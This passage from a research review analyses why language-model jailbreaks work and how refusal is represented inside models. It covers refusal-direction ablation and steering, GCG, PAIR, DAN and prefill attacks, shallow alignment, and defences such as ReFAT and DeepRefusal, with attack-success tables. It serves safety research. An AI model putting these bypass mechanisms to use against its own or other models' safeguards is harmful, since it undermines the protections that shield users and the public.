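A vector derived from one type of jailbreak counteracts the other types almost completely. Random vectors alone stopped 29 to 43% of the jailbreaks, so the middle column has to be compared with that baseline. Relative to it, the harmfulness component accounts for about 70% of the effect in the two Vicuna models, about half in Qwen and almost none in MPT. Lowered harmfulness is therefore a large part of what these jailbreaks have in common in three of the models, but in MPT they must share some other factor. The Qwen figures call for caution, because subtracting the vectors also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points.

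Ball and colleagues found the same reduction when they only observed the models. In most models, successful jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. But the size of the drop didn't predict how often a jailbreak worked. A jailbreak based on poems caused a larger drop than most but succeeded on Qwen only 30% of the time, while one that casts the model as an evil confidant caused a smaller drop and succeeded 96% of the time.

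It is also unclear whether the signal that fell represents harmfulness. Ball and colleagues validated their direction by showing that adding it makes a model refuse harmless questions, but adding the refusal direction has the same effect. Their interpretation is still reasonable because they measured at the last token of the instruction, where harmfulness is easier to separate from refusal.

### Evidence that attacks differ

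Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue that jailbreaks do not share a common mechanism. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods (the 300 beyond 35 × 300 are probably the plain requests). For each of five instruction-tuned models, they trained linear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, and small transformers to predict, from the activations at the last prompt token, whether an attempt would succeed.

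When the training data included every attack method, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left one method out of training at a time and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy was only 41 to 64% in four of the models, where guessing would score 50%. Non-linear probes did no better than linear ones on the omitted methods. If all successful jailbreaks shared the same easily detected feature, a probe trained on about nine methods should have recognised it in a tenth.

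But a probe could do well on familiar attacks without detecting any cause of success, because some methods work much more often than others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best 40%. A probe that only identified a prompt's template could therefore predict success fairly well, but it would fail on a template it had never encountered. The poor results on new methods rule out a simple common feature that these probes would pick up, but Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there could still be a more complicated one.

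The probes found something that affects behaviour. Kirch and colleagues adjusted the activations of each model's middle layer in the direction that a probe associated with jailbreak success or failure, then tested the models on 100 plain harmful requests. Compliance averaged 21.0% with no adjustment. The small neural-network probe raised it to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%, depending on the direction. The linear probe had a smaller effect, raising it to 27.8% or lowering it to 15.2%.

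Kirch and colleagues cite Ball and colleagues' work among the studies they dispute, but the two results are compatible. Ball and colleagues asked what a jailbreak adds to a request, and whether subtracting that from a different jailbreak restores refusal. Kirch and colleagues asked what separates jailbreak attempts that succeed from those that fail. Different attacks could all push a model away from refusing, while how hard they must push depends on the request, the template and the model. Ball and colleagues also found only a weak relation between lowered harmfulness and success, which is consistent with this explanation.

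### Recognised harm without refusal

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, an attack could lower either one. Zhao and colleagues tested several kinds of jailbreak, measuring harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. Jailbreak prompts generally moved the activations to the side of accepted requests. Some prompts stayed firmly on the harmful side, so the model still distinguished them from innocent requests while complying.

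Zhao and colleagues built a detector from that remaining signal. On Qwen 2, it caught 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%.

*HARC* reports a different pattern for each of three attacks. DAN, a hand-written prompt, lowers the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR rewrites the request so that it no longer registers as harmful, yet the refusal signal is active. An attack that recasts the request as a programming task lowers both signals. With DAN and PAIR, both signals become strong again once the model is writing its answer, but by then it has already started to comply.

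PAIR complicates the claim that all attacks work by removing refusal, since it was among the four attacks Yu, Do and colleagues studied. Their direction probably mixes harmfulness and refusal, so an attack that lowers only harmfulness would still appear to move against it. The dispute over whether jailbreaks share a mechanism is partly about how finely to divide that direction.

Prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue, give an especially clear case of recognition without refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied these attacks in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A monitor reading the model's harm representation identified all the harmful requests under attack, with no false alarms on harmless ones. At the best settings, adding the harm direction to the activations restored refusal for 71 to 83% of harmful requests, but it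 also produced refusals for 40 to 50% of harmless ones. The information needed to refuse correctly was present, but strengthening the signal didn't get the model to use it correctly. Experiments that succeed in restoring refusal, such as Yu, Do and colleagues', therefore need a check on harmless requests.

### How many refusal directions are there?

So far, "the refusal direction" has meant a single vector. If there are several refusal directions, a jailbreak might lower the activation along one and leave others unchanged, and measuring along a single direction would miss what happens along the rest.

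In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some categories concerned harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or phrased as though the model were a person. The directions were clearly different. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to zero.

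Adding any of the eleven directions still had much the same effect. At high strength, each made Gemma refuse at least 98% of harmful prompts and at least 88% of harmless ones. The style of refusal varied. For instance, a direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while one from crime requests produced moral objections. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as a single control over whether the model refuses, but differ in how they make it refuse.

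Ablation supports that conclusion less well. The unmodified models refused half of the 100 harmful test prompts. In Gemma, removing a direction from any of the seven safety-related categories cut refusals from 50% to between 0 and 15%, while removing one from the other four categories left them at 34 to 45%. So those four directions can switch refusals on, but Gemma doesn't depend on them much to refuse harmful prompts. In Llama, removing any single direction left refusals at 35% or above, which Joad and colleagues take as a sign of redundant pathways. Arditi and colleagues had succeeded with a single direction in two earlier Llama 3 models, perhaps partly because they selected the best one from many layers and token positions, whereas Joad and colleagues used a fixed middle layer.

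Some of the apparent variety in refusal directions also comes from differences between the datasets used to compute them. Joad and colleagues computed two directions for general safety refusals from two datasets, and the cosine between them was only 0.66. The direction from the dataset that also supplied the four categories unrelated to safety had cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the directions for those categories, while the other direction had cosines of 0.13 to 0.31.

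Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by writing 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one question the model couldn't answer because it concerned something fictional or unsupported, one request it should refuse for safety, and a nearly identical acceptable version of each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal then had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, well above most of the comparable figures from Joad and colleagues. Probes trained on safety refusals detected refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on refusals from ignorance detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. Son and colleagues describe a shared signal that commits the model to refusing, followed in later layers by features that specify the reason.

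Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they listed the 1,000 Gemma features that best separated refused harmful prompts from accepted harmless ones. At layer 9, 591 features appeared on all eleven lists, and the number fell to 421 by layer 31. Other features belonged to only one or a few categories. A single direction is therefore a useful summary of many features that usually act together, which explains why steering with it works so well and why it leaves out a lot.

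A shared signal for declining would fit with the behavior of the untuned LLaMA 1, which refused harmful requests with replies that it did not understand them. Safety tuning might have linked harmful requests to a more general way of declining that the model had learned from ordinary text. But Son et al. and Joad et al. tested only instruction-tuned models, so tuning could equally have produced the shared features.

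### Why the location doesn't give the origin

Even if safety tuning supplies the refusal signal and jailbreaks lower it, safety tuning is not necessarily the source of the vulnerability, because the part that fails may not be the cause of the failure.

Either origin could explain the trace that Arditi and colleagues recorded in the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B. The base model's heads may already have moved their attention to strings like the adversarial suffix, and safety tuning may have built refusal on top of them. The weakness would then come from pretraining, even though the signal that disappears was added later. Or tuning may have changed those heads so that they attend to harmful requests only under narrow conditions, in which case the weakness came with tuning. Running the same prompts through the base checkpoint could distinguish these explanations by showing whether the corresponding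 heads shift their attention there too. The experiments on jailbreak prompts described here used only instruction-tuned models.

Evidence that a jailbreak disrupts harm recognition also wouldn't show whether the vulnerability comes from pretraining or safety tuning. A jailbreak that makes a request look harmless may exploit what the model learned in pretraining, for example that alarming sentences in fiction are usually innocent. But safety tuning also influences which signs of harm the model relies on, and may have made it rely too heavily on blunt wording. Even cases where the model still recognizes harm but doesn't refuse are ambiguous, because the link and tuning hypotheses both predict them.

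One result from Kirch and colleagues gives some support to the idea that the vulnerabilities originate before safety tuning. Their probes carried over to new attacks best in Ministral 8B, which they describe as having no explicit safety tuning, with average accuracies of 74 to 79%. Adjusting the model's activations also changed how often it complied, so features that govern compliance can apparently exist without dedicated safety training. But Ministral had been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show that these features come from pretraining.

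### Training with the refusal direction removed

When a weakness shows up as a missing refusal signal, one possible remedy is to train the model to refuse harmful requests without that signal, whatever the weakness's origin. Yu, Do and colleagues tried this with refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). They fine-tuned on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 ordinary conversations, plus 150 harmless requests that sound risky. On a random share of the harmful examples, they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations, so that training rewarded refusals based on other signs of harm. Because the direction changes during training, they recomputed it every four steps. After training, the model runs with the direction left in place.

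This replaces adversarial training, which takes more compute because it searches at each step for a damaging change to the prompt or the activations and then trains against it. Yu, Do and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible change, because refusal directions from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random vectors. This is weak evidence, since a random vector in thousands of dimensions rarely lines up with a direction that matters to the model. The results are more persuasive. The table compares attack success in the original models, in models given ordinary refusal training on the same data, and in models trained with ReFAT.

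| Model and training | Suffix search (GCG) | Rewriting (PAIR) | Hand-written templates | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 57.5% | 43.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
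| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 7B, ordinary | 54.7% | 29.5% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

More refusal examples alone did almost nothing for Llama, but training on the same examples with the refusal direction removed cut the success of the two automated attacks by half or more. Other performance fell only slightly. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, went from 7.24 to 6.98, and its MMLU score went from 65.9 to 65.2. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless but risky-sounding requests, down from 92.4%, and ordinary refusal training had the same effect. ReFAT needed about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning, while two competing forms of adversarial training needed roughly ten times the computation. Both did better than ReFAT against suffix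 search on Llama, one slightly and the other clearly, with a 9.1% attack success rate for the latter.

The suffixes that still worked often pushed the model into another language or slang. Yu, Do and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from standard English requests, and they suggest using more varied requests.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined the same idea with a second kind of training example. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Some of its examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They tested each part separately on Llama 3 8B, so their results help diagnose the vulnerability as well as defend against it.

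| Training | Code-based attack | Suffix search (GCG) | Prefilled answer | Refusal direction removed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1% | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 6.89 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 58.8% | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 6.27 |
| Harmful openings only | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% | 6.28 |
| Direction removed only | 5.2% | 50.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.62 |
| DeepRefusal (both) | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5.94 |

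GCG suffixes probably exploit two weaknesses, the thin refusal signal and the model's tendency to continue an answer once it has begun. Training without the refusal direction made the model immune to removal of that direction, yet half of the GCG attacks still succeeded, which suggests that the suffixes do more than lower the refusal direction. The attacks became rare only when the model had also learned to refuse after a harmful opening. Xie and colleagues ran GCG on only 100 requests, but for DeepRefusal the average success rate across three random seeds was 3%, close to the figure in the table. ReFAT reduced GCG success without training on harmful openings, so the details of training matter as well.

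The two groups disagree on whether to recompute the direction during training. Xie and colleagues tried recomputing it, as ReFAT does, but removing the direction still produced compliance 75.8% of the time, so they computed it once in advance. Yu, Do and colleagues report only 10.4% for Llama with recomputation, although they tested a slightly different intervention, which sets the component along the direction to its average for harmless requests rather than to zero.

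DeepRefusal reduces ordinary usefulness more than ReFAT does. Llama's MT-Bench score fell by almost a point, compared with about two-thirds of that drop under ordinary refusal training, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 72.4. Removing the refusal direction more often during training made the model safer, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On 200 harmless requests that sound risky, the model wrongly refused 20.0% when training never removed the direction, 28.5% at the chosen probability of 0.5, and 49.5% when training always removed it.

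Its protection was also uneven across models. Success rates for harmful requests translated into five languages fell below 6% in all four models that Xie and colleagues tested, which is encouraging given ReFAT's trouble with other languages. But Llama 2 7B still complied 36.9% of the time when they removed its refusal direction, and the code-based attack still worked on Mistral 7B 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5%.

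## What safety tuning changes inside a model

Safety tuning could give a model new features, including a refusal signal unlike anything in the base model, or it could keep the features from pretraining and change which inputs activate them and what effects they have. The weaknesses of a new refusal signal would probably come from tuning. If tuning reuses old features, a jailbreak might exploit either those features or the connections tuning made between them.

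### Testing for new features

Researchers can look for new features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary that Joad and colleagues used to compare types of refusal. Its encoder computes a score for every feature and keeps only the k highest, setting the rest to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds up the results:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

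Here x is the activation vector, z is the list of scores and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise the squared distance between x and $\hat{x}$. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in a recognisable concept, such as Python code.

An autoencoder trained on a base model learns only the base model's features. If a researcher applies it to the chat version, it should fail to reconstruct any feature that tuning created.

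*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) ran this test on two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, at an early, a middle and a late layer. Each autoencoder learned 65,536 features from 2 billion tokens of web text, and 100 of them could be active at a time. The paper measured the share of variance in the activations that the reconstruction left unexplained. Moving from web text to chat text, still in the base model, raised this share by about 5%. Moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, for a total of 7 to 8%. Compared with autoencoders trained directly on the chat models, the loss was about 9%.

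Most of the loss therefore came from the change in text, and tuning itself added little. Qwen 2.5 lost almost nothing, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data. The 9% may be an underestimate, because the chat autoencoders were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

Galichin and colleagues checked whether these losses are small only because tuning barely changes the activations. They looked at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. Even there, the autoencoder's squared error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. Of the features active in either model, only 10 to 50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the dictionary stays useful while tuning changes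 when its features are active.

The overlap figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. A dictionary this large probably contains many near-duplicates, so a small change in the activations could swap one feature for a similar one. The average reconstruction loss is also a poor measure of changes related to safety, because few tokens in ordinary conversations involve a refusal. A new refusal feature could be crucial on harmful requests and hardly affect the average.

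### How much of the refusal direction is old?

For this reason, Galichin and colleagues studied refusal separately in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction and then tried to rebuild it from features in the base model's dictionary. They picked the 64 features whose activity was highest on harmful requests relative to harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. For each set, they found the combination of features that came closest to the refusal direction. The two sets shared only 5 features.

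They then tested both reconstructions in the chat model. The safety score, the share of the model's responses to 100 harmful requests that a classifier judged safe, was 1.0 before any intervention.

| | Features chosen from chat activations | Features chosen from base activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of its squared length reproduced | 26% | 12% |
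| Safety score after ablation | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Harmless requests refused after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

Ablating the first reconstruction worked as well as ablating the refusal direction itself. This is surprising because the reconstruction has a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so removing it takes away only about 26% of a signal along that direction. The model's refusals may depend mostly on the part of the direction that the old features can express, though ablating at every layer could also have compounded the effect. Adding the reconstruction worked less well, perhaps partly because it is only about half as long as the refusal direction.

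Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning repurposes existing features. However, 74% of the refusal direction remains unreconstructed, and this part could include new features or old ones that the autoencoder missed. The autoencoder learned from web text, where requests to an assistant are rare, and Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on chat-focused text could approximate refusal directions using a base model's features. Limiting the reconstruction to 64 features would also leave part of the direction unreconstructed.

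Some of the gap between 0.51 and 0.34 may reflect the prompt format. The refusal direction and the first set both come from the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template, whereas the second set comes from a base model reading a plainer format. Running the base model on the chat template would help show how much the format matters. Both sets do much better than chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would reach a cosine of at most about 0.17 on average. It would also help to know what the 64 features respond to in ordinary text, because using features for apologies would be a quite different change from using features for crime.

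Safety tuning can produce a new refusal direction even if it combines features the model learned in pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the refusal direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B has very low cosine similarity to those in its SFT and instruct versions, and that steering the tuned models with the base direction mostly failed. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a low similarity, because *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that directions recomputed from resampled prompts had cosine similarities above 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

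Transfer from base to chat also failed in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the models in which Kissane and colleagues had found that the chat direction controls the base model's refusals. The angle between the two directions can't explain why transfer works only one way, because the angle is symmetric. Unless the two studies' steering strengths account for the difference, the later layers of the tuned models must respond to something that the base direction lacks.

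Most of this change seems to happen early in tuning. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* compares OLMo checkpoints and finds that the refusal direction found after SFT stays closely aligned with the final model's direction through every later stage, but ablating it has a larger effect after DPO than after SFT.

### Features specific to the chat model

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each token, it computes one set of feature scores from both models' activations. Each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. If a feature's base direction has a length near zero, the feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations. Researchers had taken such "chat-only" features to be products of tuning.

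In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that many of the features identified as chat-only are artefacts. The original training method penalises the length of every direction, so it can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even when the base model uses the feature weakly. It can also represent a shared concept with one feature for the chat model and a different combination of features for the base model. They tested for both problems by measuring how well each feature's chat direction explained the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original method failed this check.

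They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features across a batch of text instead of using a length penalty. Most of its chat-only features passed. Several concern refusal and have different triggers. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another is active on stereotyping remarks but completely inactive on a question about making a weapon.

These features also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template markers, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal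 forms.

This finding and feature drift can both hold in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, which both studies used, because drift would show up in a crosscoder as a new feature. Suppose the base model has a direction for crime that is active on news stories, and tuning makes the same direction active on users' requests as well. The crosscoder gives each feature one score per token, shared by both models. On a user's request, the direction is active in the chat model but inactive in the base model, so the crosscoder needs a feature whose direction in the base model is zero. That feature would count as chat-only even though the base model already had the same direction.

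Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one with a changed activation pattern using their method. One way to do so would be to look up each chat-only direction in a dictionary trained on the base model alone. In both studies, tuning changes which features are active on harmful requests, but without that comparison, it's unclear how many of the directions are new.

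### Is harm already recognised in the base model?

If tuning mainly changes when features are active, the base model should already contain the information needed to identify a harmful request. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the base and chat versions of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations at the last token could separate harmful from normal requests with over 95% accuracy within the first few layers, and accuracy was about the same in base and chat models. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) likewise found individual units in base models that largely separate harmful from harmless requests.

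The classifiers behind the 95% figure could have picked up differences in style or vocabulary, because Zhou and colleagues took their harmful requests from three safety benchmarks but had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones. Pairs of requests that differ only in whether they are harmful would make a harder test.

Zhou and colleagues applied each model's output layer to its intermediate activations to see which words they favoured after the early layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, roughly layers 16 to 24 favoured positive words for normal requests. For harmful requests, aligned models favoured negative words or the openings of refusals. The base model favoured neutral words such as "answer" for both kinds of request. On this account, the model learns to recognise harm during pretraining, and tuning connects that recognition to a negative reaction that later becomes a refusal. Across seven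 chat models, those whose middle layers reacted more consistently to harmful requests were less vulnerable to jailbreaks (the correlation was −0.81, though seven models is a small sample).

Zhou and colleagues also argue that jailbreaks break this connection and leave recognition intact, which is close to the link hypothesis. Their classifiers distinguished jailbreak prompts, plain harmful requests and normal requests with at least 97% accuracy by layer 5, while the middle layers' reactions to jailbreaks became mixed or positive. But like Kirch and colleagues' probes, these classifiers could succeed only by detecting an attack's template. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence for the same claim. They found that some jailbreak prompts stay on the harmful side of the model's own harmfulness signal.

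Another experiment replaced one middle-layer activation from a harmful request with one from a normal request, which raised Vicuna 7B's compliance rate from 11% to 79%. This confirms that the middle layers matter, but it can't show which signal a jailbreak disrupts, because the transplanted activation lacked both the harm signal and the refusal signal.

### How specific harms lead to a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the connection between harm and refusal in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a network with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLP layers. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features influence which others when the model predicts the next word, and test the graph by changing those features in the original model.

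Lindsey and colleagues found two connected groups of features. Features in the first group respond to particular dangers, such as software backdoors, and are active mostly in text like that used in pretraining. These feed into a second group of general "harmful request" features, which respond to many kinds of harm, typically when a user asks an assistant for something inappropriate. The general features then activate others that produce the refusal. The researchers suggest that a model learns many separate categories of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning combines them into the general features.

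This explanation of how old and new parts could combine is plausible, but the evidence about timing is indirect. They didn't trace the same connections in a base version of the model. They did find very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. However, a dictionary learns features for the text it is trained on, and pretraining text contains few refusals by an assistant, so these dictionaries could miss refusal features that the model has.

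A specific harm has to activate the general harmful-request features before the model refuses, so a jailbreak can work by preventing that activation. Lindsey and colleagues traced one partly successful jailbreak that hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle. The model wrote the name correctly without first representing the whole word. Separate features each promoted a few letters, and nothing combined them into the concept, so there was little to activate the harmful-request features.

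The model still didn't refuse after it wrote the word. Features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were both active, but the model had apparently not combined them into a request to make the weapon. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating a feature for making the weapon at ten times the strength it later reached. This activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the probability of a refusal to at most 6%.

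The specific features became strongly active only after the model had begun to answer, and it finished the sentence before refusing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes the delay to features that favour grammatical and consistent text, which compete with the refusal once a sentence has begun.

Two of the hypotheses about origins fit different stages of this jailbreak. The model's failure to connect the weapon with the request for instructions fits the link hypothesis. Its tendency to finish a sentence seems to come from next-token prediction, as the inheritance hypothesis would suggest, but confirming this would require running the prompt on a base model.

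Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a variant of the same prompt that spelled out the weapon's name letter by letter. The model refused, but the features for making the weapon had no visible role in the refusal. It also refused a harmless version that asked about detecting the weapon. The researchers speculate that the spelling resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse during training, but the graph didn't show the cause. If they are right, safety tuning also taught the model to refuse some prompts because of how they look, which would protect against familiar attacks without making the model better at recognizing harm.

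These traces are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also doesn't explain how attention selects earlier tokens, which matters here because the failure to combine two pieces of information probably involved attention.

### Moving weights from an aligned model

Features describe how tuning changes activations. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights responsible for those changes. They copied parts of an aligned model into an unaligned model with the same architecture and counted how often the hybrid refused.

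Neither of the two model pairs isolates the effect of safety tuning on a purely pretrained model. The first compares an unaligned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained to reason, with an aligned one, RealSafe-R1-7B. The second compares Llama 3.1 8B with a model fine-tuned from its instruct version, so the two may differ by more than safety training.

The table gives results for the first pair on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Zong and colleagues kept only requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered, so the scale runs from 0 for the unaligned model to 100 for the aligned one.

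| Weights copied from the aligned model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights in layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |

MLP weights restored far more refusals than attention weights, in the Llama pair as well. But there are about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights in the first architecture and four times as many in the second, so the comparison doesn't show that an average MLP weight matters more for refusal. The MLP weights also brought over a third of the aligned model's mistaken refusals.

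Zong and colleagues also emphasise the MLP weights in layers 8 to 11. They added groups of four layers one at a time, always choosing the group that helped most, and they chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches. This result is weaker evidence for a special location than it sounds. In the table's test, this group produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for the next best. In one of the six searches, no single group produced any refusals, and in another, five groups tied for first place. Counts of other safe answers broke these ties.

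The groups also interact. The hybrid refused 64 harmful requests with six of the seven groups and 61 with all seven. That drop could be chance, but on one of the smaller tests of 30 requests, refusals fell from 24 to 19. Weights that tuning adjusted together may work poorly when only some are present, so a transplant can underestimate what a part does in the complete model.

The hybrids provide some evidence that safety tuning reuses what was already in the model. The hybrid with aligned MLP weights refused 61 of the harmful requests even though its attention weights came from the unaligned model. The unaligned attention must have passed along enough information about the requests for the aligned MLP layers to produce refusals. Similarly, the hybrid with an aligned second half refused 44 requests, even though its early layers had not been safety-trained.

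The Llama pair gave the opposite result. Copying the first half of the layers restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals out of 30 on the three benchmarks, while copying the second half restored at most 2 on any of them. In this pair, the changes that mattered most were in the first 16 layers. Zhou and colleagues saw reactions to harm appear in the words ranked highest at layers 16 to 24, but the changes that produce those reactions may start earlier.

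## How the form of refusal training makes refusals fragile

Safety tuning seems to supply most of an aligned model's refusal signal, even when it builds that signal from features learned in pretraining. The refusals it teaches are very uniform, which may be why the signal is easy to break. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An aligned version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

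They then made base models start their answers in the same way. The base version of Llama 2 7B normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only to 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write those words seldom go on to help, and the base models had evidently learned this pattern from ordinary text.

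Tuning can therefore suppress a harmful answer by lowering only the probability of its first token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.9. Cutting the 0.6 to 0.001 makes the product negligible. But if something other than the model supplies the first token, the model still produces the rest with probability 0.9.

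To see whether real models take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to an aligned model and its base model, one token at a time, and compared their predictions at each position with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two models agree. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, D was much larger at the first few tokens than later in the answer. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and argue that it explains why several attacks work. Prefill attacks supply an agreeable opening directly, suffix searches usually look for text that makes one likely, and unusual sampling settings sometimes produce one by chance.

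A fine-tuning experiment tests the idea causally. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, and changed its predictions for the first few tokens most. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that mainly kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, the rate rose to only 4.6%. Protecting the first five tokens would not help this much if refusal depended on changes throughout the answer.

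### Why training changes the opening most

Refusals are fragile partly because people writing example responses for training don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply these examples either, because it scores the model's own answers, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad start that the training could penalise.

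Lyu, Cai and colleagues add an argument about gradients in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). In SFT, the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 at the start of an answer, the gradient's size is 0.98. If it gives the next word of an established refusal a probability of 0.99, the size is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that if a base model is nearly certain of every later token, a limited amount of SFT or DPO with small enough steps leaves its later predictions almost unchanged.

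Real models are less certain than the proof assumes. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, the push is still half its maximum, and a refusal can be hundreds of tokens long. The argument may still hold because the same refusal can continue in many different wordings. Training on the later tokens would then mostly teach the model how to phrase a refusal and have little effect on whether it refuses.

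### The pull of a bad start

Shallow alignment explains why tuning fails to stop a harmful answer that has already begun, but not why the model tends to continue it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon traced this tendency to pretraining by running the same experiment on a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

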